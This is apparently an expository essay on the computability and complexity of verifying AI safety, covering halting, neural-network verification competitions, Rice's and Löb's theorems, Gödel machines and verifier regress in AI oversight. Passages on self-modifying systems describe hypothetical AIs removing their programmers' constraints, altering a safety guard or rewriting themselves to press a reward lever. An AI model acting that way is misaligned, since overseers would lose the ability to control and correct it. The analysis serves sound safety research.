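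A deterministic machine whose whole memory, including its place in the program, has m bits can be in at most 2^m configurations. If it receives no input after it starts, each configuration determines everything it does next. If it is still running after 2^m steps, it has gone through 2^m + 1 configurations, counting the first, so at least one has occurred twice and the machine will repeat the same loop for ever. Every such machine therefore either halts within 2^m steps or never halts.

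A checking program can determine whether a machine with m bits of memory halts by simulating it and counting its steps. The program outputs "halts" if the simulation ends and "never halts" if the count passes 2^m. It needs m bits for the simulated memory, about m more for the counter, and a small amount for its own instructions, so checking a machine with one gigabyte of memory takes slightly more than two gigabytes.

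The main obstacle is time. A machine with 80 bits can run for about 1.2 × 10²⁴ steps, which a computer simulating 10¹⁸ steps a second would complete in two weeks. With 100 bits, the same computer could take 40,000 years. With a million bits, an eighth of a megabyte, the number of steps can have 301,030 digits.

Melo and colleagues answer the finiteness reply by arguing that verifying any finite computer takes "a much larger computer", which in turn needs a larger one to verify it, and so on. But the step counter can decide halting with only twice the memory. Some increase is unavoidable, because an adversary can run the verifier on its own code and do the opposite of what the verifier predicts. Such an adversary must be at least as large as the verifier, so a verifier with 2m bits that checks only m-bit machines never has to check it, and no contradiction arises. Although no finite computer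 can verify all finite computers, verifying one machine takes only one larger computer.

A similar limit applies to predicting programs with bounded running time. *Free Agency and Determinism* describes an argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd about programs that must reach a decision within T steps. One program can predict all their decisions by running them. But no general method can always predict them in much less than T steps, because a program could then run the method on itself and do the opposite of what it predicted, all within T steps.

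A door controller keeps receiving readings, so each of its configurations can lead to several others. For a controller with m bits of memory, a search that recorded every configuration it reached might need 2^m bits, which would take a much larger computer. In 1970, Walter Savitch found a method that needs only about m² bits. To check whether a controller can get from configuration A to configuration B within 2^k steps, the method tries every configuration C as a halfway point. For each C, it checks whether the controller can get from A to C, and then from C to B, within half as many steps each. The second check reuses the memory of the first. The halving stops after about m levels, each of which stores a few m-bit configurations. Checking a million-bit controller would take roughly 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes. The method saves memory but takes even longer than the simple search.

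These calculations require a fixed m. If a system can rent storage as it runs, m has to include all the storage it could ever obtain.

### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues propose to build AI systems that are certain to halt. A feed-forward network already does, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations on every input. If its inputs have L bits, one could run it on all 2^L of them and pass each output to the judge. Alignment by the judge's standard is therefore decidable, although Melo and colleagues accept that this check is intractable.

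Even short prompts have too many possible values to check one by one. "Please open the door" has 20 characters, or 160 bits at eight bits each, and there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible inputs of that length. A billion computers, each checking a billion inputs a second, would take about 5 × 10²² years to check them all, more than a trillion times the age of the universe. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping running times and numbers of states near 2^80 instead of 2^1,000,000, but 2^80 inputs would cover only prompts of ten characters.

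A language model is also not guaranteed to halt unless something limits how long it runs. It produces text until it generates an end marker, which might never happen, so developers stop it after a fixed number of steps. An agent program adds an outer loop that calls the model repeatedly and feeds the results back in. This loop may continue indefinitely even if each call ends. Some reasoning systems deliberately prolong the inner loop of text generation by inserting "Wait" when the model is about to end its reasoning. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that covers the whole run, or a mechanism inside the model that eventually puts it in a final state it cannot leave, whatever the input.

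Making halting decidable does not in general make alignment decidable, though they also write that it does. Safety is undecidable even among door controllers that always answer, because their lists of readings can have any length. The argument about feed-forward networks works because L is fixed. A fixed limit on an agent's steps works for the same reason, since the agent can read only a limited amount of input in that time.

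Another of their proposals is to give the system a reason to stop. Its utility after t steps in state s would be U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R is a reward and C is a cost that keeps rising and eventually exceeds every possible reward. Contrary to their claim, these two conditions on C do not guarantee halting. Suppose the reward after t steps is 1 − 1/2^t and the cost is 2 − 1/2^(t+1). The cost always rises and always exceeds the reward, but each further step adds twice as much reward as cost. Utility therefore climbs from −1.5 towards −1 for ever, and the system always gains utility by continuing.

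Melo and colleagues also suggest an exponential penalty, which avoids this problem if rewards stay within a fixed range, because the penalty for another step eventually exceeds any possible gain. This works only if the system maximises the utility that includes the penalty, which someone would have to verify, whereas a counter outside the system stops it whatever its goal.

### What it costs to verify a neural network

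A verifier can use the network's structure instead of checking inputs one by one. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two modes, the network is a linear function and is easy to check. But n units have up to 2^n combinations of modes. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed counterexample is quick to check.

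A benchmark in the annual competition for verification tools shows where this difficulty comes from. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how the benchmark turns logical formulas into networks. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and a solution is a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies every clause. The network has one input per variable. Its first output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy all the clauses, and its second output is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. A method that could verify every ReLU network quickly would also solve every such formula quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

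Practical tools avoid checking most of the cases. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates lower and upper bounds on the values in the network over a whole region of inputs. If the bounds show that a unit's values are all positive or all negative, its mode is settled. If the result is inconclusive, the tool takes a unit whose mode is unsettled and recalculates the bounds separately for each of its two modes.

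*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year, and eleven entered in 2026. The benchmarks range from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because the questions about the image classifier range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole picture. The proposers cut the vision transformers down to two or three layers to make them easier to verify.

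The researchers who proposed another benchmark ran the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 questions about image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. It left 2,994 questions, about 5%, unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. The hardest network classified 85% of the test pictures correctly. For 60% of all the pictures, the tool proved that no change of up to 2/255 in any pixel value would alter the network's correct answer, and it ran out of time on 14%.

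These proofs concern small changes to particular pictures. The competition's nearest equivalent for language uses classifiers with 128 hidden units, which sort sentences after a language model has turned them into lists of numbers. The tools verify the classifier, not the language model. Most of the competition's questions also concern what a network returns for given inputs. Sasaki and colleagues report on a sister competition for control systems, in which the network's output affects its next input.

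Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different system from the one that runs. Many tools model arithmetic with exact real numbers, but computers round, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the verdict on inputs very close to a boundary can depend on how the computer does the arithmetic. The tools may also contain errors. The competition organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they include networks with counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find.

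### Transformers and very long inputs

Language models are transformers, which process text of varying length using attention, a mechanism that lets each position in the text draw information from others. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether any text makes a given transformer answer yes. An example is whether a content filter ever approves a forbidden request. They prove that this question is undecidable for an idealised class of transformers with unlimited numerical precision, because such a transformer can check solutions to a tiling puzzle of unlimited size.

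The question becomes decidable if the transformer stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. It also becomes decidable if texts have a maximum length of n symbols, but its complexity then depends on how one measures the size of the problem. If the limit adds n to that size, the problem is NP-complete for a sufficiently expressive class of transformers. If the limit adds only the number of binary digits in n, which is 20 for a million symbols, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time.

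Fixed precision helps for much the same reason that a finite machine must repeat a state. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) gives a proof for a different kind of language model, which carries a state of fixed size from one symbol to the next. If the same state occurs at two points in an accepted text, the model will still accept the text when everything between them is deleted. So if a model with L layers, d dimensions and b bits per number accepts any text, it accepts one with at most 2^(2Ldb) symbols. Even with two layers, four dimensions and eight bits, that limit is about 3 × 10³⁸.

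Transformers can be harder still to analyse. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin prove in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. This means the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with exponential memory, and known methods for such problems can take doubly exponential time. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

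The proof uses a transformer that accepts only a complete record of a very large counter running from all zeros to all ones. Each row of the record shows the counter at one moment. The transformer uses attention to find the same column in the previous row and check that each digit follows correctly. The counter has 2^n digits, but the transformer's size grows only polynomially with n. The shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which for n = 10 is more than 10³⁰⁸.

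No deployed language model could read such a text. A developer who asks only about prompts of up to a million tokens (the units of text a model reads) faces a much easier problem than the unlimited one, though it is still hard in the worst case. In Bergsträßer and colleagues' model, each attention head also reads from a single position, whereas real transformers blend information from many. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) describes this simplification as a step towards understanding real transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode such large counters, and they show that changing how attention breaks ties can lower the complexity to NEXPTIME. They consider transformers "largely out of reach" of current verification tools, which is consistent with the small size of the models in the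 competition.

### Safety on every finite machine

Gumbau Mezquita disagrees with Melo and colleagues. He argues that a general AI needs a guarantee that covers all finite systems, partly because the AI may modify itself, and that such a guarantee is undecidable. He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

The theorem concerns finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, and sentences of first-order logic, such as "every object precedes some other object". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure, provided that the language has at least one relation between two objects. The proof is another reduction from halting. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M:

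1. Moments and tape squares follow one another in order.
2. At the first moment, M is in its starting state with its input on the tape.
3. Each later moment follows from the one before by M's rules.
4. At some moment, M halts.

If the machine M halts, its run is a finite structure that satisfies the sentence; otherwise, no finite structure satisfies it. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever, and no algorithm can list exactly the machines that run forever.

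Suppose a door controller is safe if it keeps the door shut. For any program e, we can define a series of controllers in which controller n has just enough memory to run e for n steps, and opens the door if e halts in that time. Each controller is finite, and anyone can check whether it is safe by running e for n steps. But all the controllers are safe exactly when e never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every e.

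Few people need a guarantee that covers every finite memory size. Someone who installs a controller knows how much memory it has, and someone who sells it for many computers can set a maximum, which leaves finitely many sizes to check. Gumbau Mezquita is right that checking all sizes up to n, for every n, amounts to checking all finite structures, but checking all sizes up to one chosen n is decidable.

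A guarantee for every memory size would be useful for software that may run on any future computer, or for a system that can add to its own memory. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a single algorithm that handles every specification, as Rice's theorem does for programs, but it does not rule out such a guarantee for a particular design. For example, one short proof shows that the guarded door controller is safe at every memory size.

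### What worst-case hardness says about one system

Gumbau Mezquita's second objection is that checking even a single finite structure can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in this class. Deciding whether a machine with m bits ever halts is a standard example. The step counter solves it with about 2m bits but may need 2^m steps. Gumbau Mezquita describes the obstacle as an "explosion of memory", but problems in PSPACE do not need large amounts of memory, and the likely explosion is in time.

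Hardness of this kind also describes how the computing resources needed grow over an infinite family of questions, so a single system cannot be PSPACE-hard. His example is chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions by his count. He argues that finding an efficient way to monitor it would be equivalent to settling whether PSPACE equals P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. But the complexity results for chess concern N × N boards as N grows, so they don't determine how hard the ordinary 8 × 8 game is, which is one finite case.

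A particular system can be much easier to verify than the worst case, as computer arithmetic shows. Questions about multiplying whole numbers are undecidable when the numbers can be any size, but decidable when their size is fixed. Even then, one family of verification methods represents circuits as diagrams, which must be exponentially large for multiplication. *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2017) nevertheless constructs short proofs of many properties of the most widely used multiplier circuits. Engineers chose these circuits for their regular structure, which the proofs can follow.

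Gumbau Mezquita also claims that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. An algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps is slower than any polynomial-time algorithm but far faster than an exponential one. For n = 1,000, it takes about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2^n. P ≠ PSPACE could hold even if every problem in PSPACE had such an algorithm.

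PSPACE-hardness alone cannot support the claim either. Some PSPACE-complete problems can be solved in 2^n steps on inputs of length n. Padding each input with blanks to length n² gives a problem that is still PSPACE-complete, but the algorithm takes only about 2^√N steps on inputs of the new length N, which is sub-exponential. To rule out sub-exponential procedures, Gumbau Mezquita would need a stronger assumption and an argument about his specific verification problem.

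This mistake does not affect his "trilemma", that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, because there he defines tractable as running in polynomial time. A sound and complete verifier that ran in polynomial time would solve PSPACE-hard problems in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ PSPACE. The argument is valid for a verifier that must handle every specification in the logic he uses, which can express any problem in PSPACE. He asserts without proof that alignment requires such a logic. Door safety depends only on whether the controller can reach a configuration that opens the door on a person. A weaker logic can express this, and a search can check it in time polynomial in the number of configurations, although that number may be 2^m.

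A verifier for a narrower class, such as door controllers that begin with the guard, can have all three properties. For broader classes, the competition tools set a time limit and return no verdict when it runs out, so they are not complete. The trilemma implies that some such failures are unavoidable if P ≠ PSPACE, but it does not predict how often they occur. In that test, the failure rate for α,β-CROWN ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the six image classifiers.

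## Systems that modify themselves and systems that check one another

A proof that a door controller is safe applies to the program examined. If the controller rewrites its own code, the proof may no longer apply. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this rules out lasting guarantees for general AI, and that having a second AI supervise the first does not help. He bases both arguments on Rice's theorem, but in both cases he claims more than it supports.

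### A change as a map from program to program

Gumbau Mezquita numbers all programs and represents self-modification as a computable function Φ that returns a result for every number. A system that now runs program x will run program Φ(x) after its next change, then Φ(Φ(x)), and so on. The safety property P stays the same throughout, because any system would meet a standard that changed with it.

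He also requires that when two programs compute the same function, their replacements under Φ compute the same function as each other. Many real changes to code do not meet this requirement. For example, an update that deletes the first line of every program can have different effects on two programs that behaved identically.

His Theorem 7 is that no algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status, meaning both have P or both lack it. The theorem holds when the silent program, which never returns anything, lacks P both before and after the change, and at least one program that has P loses it.

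The proof uses Rice's theorem to show that the property "keeps its safety status under Φ" is undecidable. The theorem applies because the property is semantic (Φ respects behaviour) and non-trivial (the silent program has it and the program that loses P does not).

The proof works whenever at least one program keeps its status and at least one does not, so the conditions on the silent program are stricter than necessary. This matters for the door because a silent controller is safe.

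### Programs already known to be safe

Gumbau Mezquita infers from Theorem 7 that no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and decide whether it will still be safe after the next change. But the theorem covers all programs, including those whose present safety is unknown, and the problem may be undecidable only because of those programs.

It does so in his own example, where P is the property of returning an answer on every input, and Φ changes a program so that it gives the same answer as before on input 0 but runs forever on every other input. No program has P after this change, so an algorithm that always answers "it will lose P" is right about every program known to have P. This Φ leaves a program's status with respect to P unchanged exactly when the program lacked P to begin with, so in this example Theorem 7 only restates that P is undecidable.

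For some other changes, the inference is correct. Suppose that a faulty update makes every door controller treat the latest reading as "clear", regardless of what it was. For any program e, take the earlier controller that receives n readings, runs e on e's own text for n steps and returns OPEN only if the run has ended. With the guard in front of it, this controller is safe. After the update, it will open the door on a person if and only if e halts on its own text. So no algorithm can decide which of these guarded controllers will remain safe, although an engineer could reject the update for all of them.

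Gumbau Mezquita also writes that a new safety check "cannot be carried out ahead of the change". But Φ is computable by definition, so a system can produce the text of the new program, Φ(x), without running that program. A sound verifier can then check the text like any other program's, and block the change if it cannot certify the new program as safe.

He is right that a system takes a risk if it starts running its new version before the verifier has finished. The alternative he considers is to halt and wait. The old version could instead keep working until the verifier approves the new one, which would delay the upgrade but not interrupt the service.

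### Changing forever and staying safe

By the second part of the corollary, an algorithm can certify lasting safety only if the system's behaviour eventually stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow AI can be certified this way, because a general system keeps changing.

A small example contradicts this. Let P again be the property of returning an answer on every input. Let each change add 1 to every answer, except that wherever the old answer was 13, the new program runs forever. This meets all the conditions of Theorem 7, since the silent program stays silent and the program that always returns 13 loses P. But if the initial program always returns 14, its successors always return 15, then 16, and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, yet a simple induction proves that every successor returns an answer on every input.

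An output filter is a more useful example. Suppose a door controller consists of the guard followed by a program X, and a change may rewrite X in any way but must leave the guard in place. Every version is then safe, even if X becomes a general-purpose AI. Computer scientists call a feature like the guard an invariant. The first version has it, every permitted change preserves it, and any version with it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita argues that separate certificates for successive versions never combine into a certificate of lasting safety. An invariant does provide such a certificate, because a single proof about the permitted changes covers all the versions.

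Near the end of his paper, he accepts that a system restricted to certain changes can fall outside Theorem 7, though it loses some capacity for self-improvement. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion about narrow AI. For the door, the loss is small, because the guard leaves every safe behaviour available.

The harder problem is to make sure that the system cannot alter the guard. If it can write to the memory that holds the guard, or reach the door's motor by another route, the proof no longer applies to the machine. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) asks whether some parts of a self-improving system, such as its goals or its verification module, must stay unchanged from one generation to the next. He expects a system to remove its programmers' constraints as it becomes more intelligent. He also suspects that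 slightly modified code may be easier to prove safe than completely new code, and he accepts that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problems with Rice's theorem.

### A machine that rewrites itself after a proof

One proposed design makes proof a condition of every change. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, describes a "Gödel machine", which starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms, A, that describe its hardware, its initial software, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function that measures success. It works as follows:

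1. The proof searcher proposes a rewrite and looks for a proof, from A, that making the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is.
2. If the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.
3. Otherwise, the software stays as it is and the search continues.

If the machine leaves its software as it is, it can still find a better rewrite later, so a proof that the present rewrite is preferable also takes possible later ones into account. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for an alternative. The machine cannot simply replace its utility function with one that gives easy rewards, because it must first prove that the replacement is useful according to the present function.

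He states this result on the assumption that A is consistent, which is not enough because consistent axioms can still be false. If A includes an axiom that pressing a lever earns a reward, when it in fact causes damage, the machine may correctly derive that it should rewrite itself to press the lever forever. The axioms about the environment must also be true, and no proof from those axioms can establish that. The theorem also concerns utility, so it guarantees safety only as far as the utility function measures it.

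The machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber concedes that perhaps only trivial improvements are provable, in the sense of "trivial" used in Rice's theorem, but he argues that the theorem's infinite domains are irrelevant to a machine with a limited lifetime. He did not need to concede this, because Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving a non-trivial fact about a particular program.

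Time is a more serious limit. The initial searcher tries short proof-generating programs and divides its time among them according to their prior probabilities. If a program has 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, its probability can be 10⁻²⁰. The search may then take on the order of 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber calls the method optimal up to a constant factor, which includes this slowdown. Yampolskiy considers such searches infeasible in practice.

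*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) relates the design to self-improving language models. In the paper's version, the system makes no change if it finds no proof within the allotted time. The check on each rewrite always ends, because an algorithm can decide whether a given proof is valid.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

A system that relies on proofs faces a further difficulty when it builds a successor that also relies on them. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes a system as trusting its successor when it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits this ability.

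Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let S be any statement. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S. The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add "S is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove S.
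3. If T does not prove S, adding "S is false" to T cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Since "S is false" contradicts the axioms of T, T proves S.

Suppose that an agent takes an action only if T proves the action safe. Before it builds a successor that follows the same rule, it must prove in T that everything the successor does will be safe. It can prove that the successor will act only on proofs in T. To conclude that an action a is safe, it must also prove in T that if T proves a safe, then a is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe. If T proved it for every action, T would prove every action safe, including opening the door on a person.

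This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system if T proves that system sound. But that successor can approve only one with a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) trace research on such agents to work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in 2013.

A Gödel machine can face the same obstacle. Schmidhuber writes that its design collapses all "meta-levels" into one, because the proof for a rewrite must account for every later rewrite it affects. But if the benefit of the first rewrite depends on later ones being good, the machine may need to prove that whatever it later proves will be true. Some rewrites avoid this because the new program never has to rely on another proof. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, and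 a short proof shows that the machine should switch to a program that does only that.

*Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* uses a model based on formal logic to show that naive approaches to self-modification fail in one of two ways. Some cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites. Others make the agent trust its successors too readily, which lets it put off an important task forever. This is known as the procrastination paradox. An agent might reason that it need not do the task today because its successor will do it tomorrow, and every successor might reason the same way.

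Yampolskiy presents Löb's theorem as an obstacle to self-improvement in general, because a system must check that its modified versions keep the original goal. The obstacle arises only if a version's safety depends on whether the statements it proves are true. The guarded controller is safe whatever program X concludes, so it can approve a successor with the same guard without relying on X's reasoning.

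Although the theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, people can still reach conclusions about the system that it cannot prove. Suppose that a checker the system cannot alter admits a new version only if that version comes with a proof in T that it never opens the door on a person. Anyone who accepts that T proves only true statements about controllers can conclude that every admitted version is safe. T cannot prove that all its theorems about controllers are true, but the checker can examine each proof without that result.

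Reasoning with probabilities may be another way to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

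### Supervisors and proof checkers

If no simple program can judge a general AI, developers might assign another AI to supervise it. The supervisor then needs checking, and so does whoever checks it. Gumbau Mezquita credits Yampolskiy with identifying this "verifier regress" in 2017 as the central problem for a theory of verifiers. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* claims more broadly that nobody can fully control advanced AI.

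Gumbau Mezquita states the regress as a theorem about a tower of supervisors, each of which verifies the system below it. He argues that a supervisor must be at least as expressive as the system it checks, because otherwise it would miss some of that system's behaviour. An adequate supervisor of a general AI would therefore be a general, self-modifying AI itself. By Theorem 7, he says, its continued reliability is undecidable, and adding another supervisor only moves the problem up a level. He applies this to "scalable oversight", proposals for using AI systems to help people supervise more capable ones, and argues that a supervisor will either be too weak to catch every violation or too expressive for anyone to certify.

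Theorem 7 is that no algorithm can judge all programs. It does not support this conclusion about a particular tower, because the supervisor at the top is a single program. People may be able to prove that this supervisor works, especially if it never modifies itself. The theorem about towers assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but a supervisor can be Turing-complete without doing so.

A supervisor can be less capable than the system it oversees if that system must supply a proof with each proposed action or change. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A checker verifies each step in a single pass through the list. Finding the proof can be far harder. Similarly, most people need some time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but they can quickly confirm that 89 × 97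 is correct. Schmidhuber notes that a search through all possible proofs takes time exponential in the length of the proof. His machine can add only valid steps to a proof, so checking the proof is trivial.

The checker can be a short program that people read and test once, and it never has to change. The AI that wrote the proof doesn't have to be honest, because dishonesty cannot make an invalid step valid. The tower of checkers can therefore end at its first level. But people must still assume that the checker runs correctly, that the axioms are true, and that the proven property is the one they want. No further proof can remove every assumption of this kind.

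Gumbau Mezquita points out that demanding proofs would also prevent an AI from taking a safe action if its proof were too complex for the verifier. Even a short safe program may have only very long safety proofs. No computable function of a program's length gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest safety proof, even among programs that have one. If there were such a limit, an algorithm could search all proofs up to that length and so distinguish every provably safe program from every unsafe one. A reduction from a variant of the halting problem shows that no algorithm can do this.

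The regress is a more serious problem when the supervisor gives a verdict without a proof, as a language model does when it rates another model's answer. People then have to trust the supervisor's judgement, and adding a second supervisor that also gives only verdicts doesn't change that. How much trust a tower of such supervisors deserves depends on how often they make mistakes and whether they make the same ones, neither of which can be learned from the theorem.

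Gumbau Mezquita has a separate theorem, Theorem 9, about verifiers that observe only a system's outputs, at each stage on a finite set of inputs that an algorithm has fixed in advance. He calls such a verifier faithful if it approves whenever all these outputs are acceptable. By the theorem, for every faithful verifier of this kind, some sequence of changing systems passes every check although every system in it violates the property. The violations occur on inputs outside the observed set, as in Agarwal's argument about finite tests.

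The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of "faithful", which requires the verifier to approve on evidence that cannot establish the property. It does not apply to a verifier that reads the program, or to tests chosen at random after the system is fixed. Gumbau Mezquita adds that unfaithful verifiers do even worse, because they either approve nothing or reject some safe system. But a sound verifier can be useful even if it rejects some safe systems.

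### A program that a trusted verifier cannot approve

People who rely on a verifier assume that its verdicts are correct. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, by Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan, examines what follows from this assumption. The paper defines three properties of an AI system that may answer a question or abstain:

- **Accurate:** every answer it gives is correct.
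- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that it is accurate. They may base this on proofs, tests or anything else, and they may be mistaken.
- **Human-level:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system can also solve it with some probability above zero.

The main theorem is that no system can have all three. The first proof concerns the question of whether a program halts on every input. Let A be the AI system. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G, which receives another program P and a record R of a computation. It works as follows:

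1. Check that R is a genuine, complete record of A examining P, that A's verdict in it is "P halts on every input", and that P accepts inputs of this form. If any of these checks fails, stop.
2. Otherwise, run P on the pair (P, R), and return something different from its result.

If A is accurate, G always halts. The checks in step 1 are finite, and G runs P only if A has classified P as halting on every input, so that run also ends.

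An accurate A nevertheless cannot approve G. Suppose that it did, and let R be the record. Given the pair (G, R), program G would run G on that same pair and return something different from the result. A program that halts cannot return two different results on one input. (The paper states this lemma for every A, but it needs the assumption of accuracy. A system that approved every program would also approve G, and G would then run forever on its own record.)

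People who trust A can therefore prove that G always halts, while A has to abstain. Much the same is true of the door controller that opens only if its verifier certifies it. In both cases, an improved system faces a new version of G.

People have an advantage over A because they make an assumption that A does not. Anyone can prove that if A is accurate, then G always halts, and A could prove this too if it could give conditional answers. People then assume that A is accurate and conclude that G always halts. If A made the same assumption and approved G, the assumption would become false. A second machine that made the assumption could approve G as safely as a person could, so the theorem separates A from any person or other machine that assumes A is accurate.

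Whether A counts as "human-level" under this definition can depend on whether people trust it, even if A itself does not change. If nobody trusts A, nobody can use its accuracy as a premise, and A may count as human-level. If people start to trust it, they can solve a problem that A cannot, so A no longer counts. But if A is in fact inaccurate, their solution may be wrong, because G may run forever on some input even though they "proved" that it always halts. The definition requires the machine never to be wrong, but it allows people to reason from a premise that they may not be able to verify.

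Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the argument of J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that human minds can see truths that no machine can prove. A central objection to that argument is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and acknowledge that A might still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

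Limiting the running time does not remove the conflict. For any limit of N steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program much like the one in Lloyd's argument. It runs A to check whether the program itself will halt within N steps, halts at once if A outputs "no", and otherwise runs forever. An accurate A must therefore use nearly all of the N steps or abstain. People who trust A can see immediately that the program will not halt in time, because it halts only if A outputs "no", and halting in time would make that answer wrong.

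Systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers also face this limit. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that always halt and that either abstain or state a probability within 0.25 of the true one. They prove that for every such system there is a program that halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains.

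## Computation as knowledge generation, and what it implies for control

A short proof checker can oversee a far more capable AI system if the system must supply a proof with each action it proposes. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, who proved the analogue of Rice's theorem for robots, build a similar requirement into the definition of computation. Since 2013 they have argued that a process computes if it generates knowledge, whatever machine carries it out, and that an explanation must show that it does. They call this the epistemic theory of computation, and they have applied it to philosophical puzzles, such as whether a rock can compute, and later to general AI. The requirement for an explanation matters for control because a verifier that must judge arbitrary programs gets no explanation of how they work.

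### Defining computation by what it produces

Computer scientists usually define computation as whatever a certain kind of machine, such as a Turing machine, does. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2015), in *What is computation*, object that definitions based on mechanisms are too broad to separate things that most people think compute from things that do not. Such definitions also tie computation to particular machines, which makes it harder to recognise elsewhere, for example in a living cell. They instead define computation by what a process produces, whatever its mechanism.

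Wiedermann and van Leeuwen use "knowledge" broadly, for skills and behaviour as well as facts. What counts as knowledge depends on a theory, which in their 2014 paper *Computation as knowledge generation, with application to the observer-relativity problem* can be a set of axioms, a map, a network of concepts or a list of restrictions. The theory need not be true. If a body of myths attributes the weather to gods, an explanation of a storm that follows from the myths counts as knowledge within that theory. This differs from ordinary usage, in which nobody can know something false.

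### Five parts and two conditions

The 2014 definition gives a computation five parts:

- T, a theory
- ω, the input, which is a piece of knowledge
- κ, the output, which is a piece of knowledge belonging to T
- Π, the process
- E, an explanation

The process Π generates κ from ω if two conditions hold:

1. κ follows from ω within T, or in symbols (T, ω) ⊢ κ.
2. E explains causally that Π produces κ when its input is ω.

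According to Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, most classical definitions mention only Π.

For example, let T be ordinary arithmetic, let ω be the request to split 91 into two whole numbers greater than 1, and let κ be the statement 91 = 7 × 13. The first condition holds because 7 × 13 = 70 + 21 = 91. Let Π be a program that divides 91 by 2, 3, 4 and so on until the remainder is 0. Dividing by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 leaves remainders of 1, 1, 3, 1 and 1, and dividing by 7 gives exactly 13. These facts, together with an account of how the computer executes Π, explain why Π stops at 7 and prints 7 × 13.

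A different process can generate the same knowledge. It searches for two squares that differ by 91, finds 100 and 9, and uses the rule a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) to get (10 − 3)(10 + 3) = 7 × 13. T, ω and κ are unchanged, but this process needs a different explanation.

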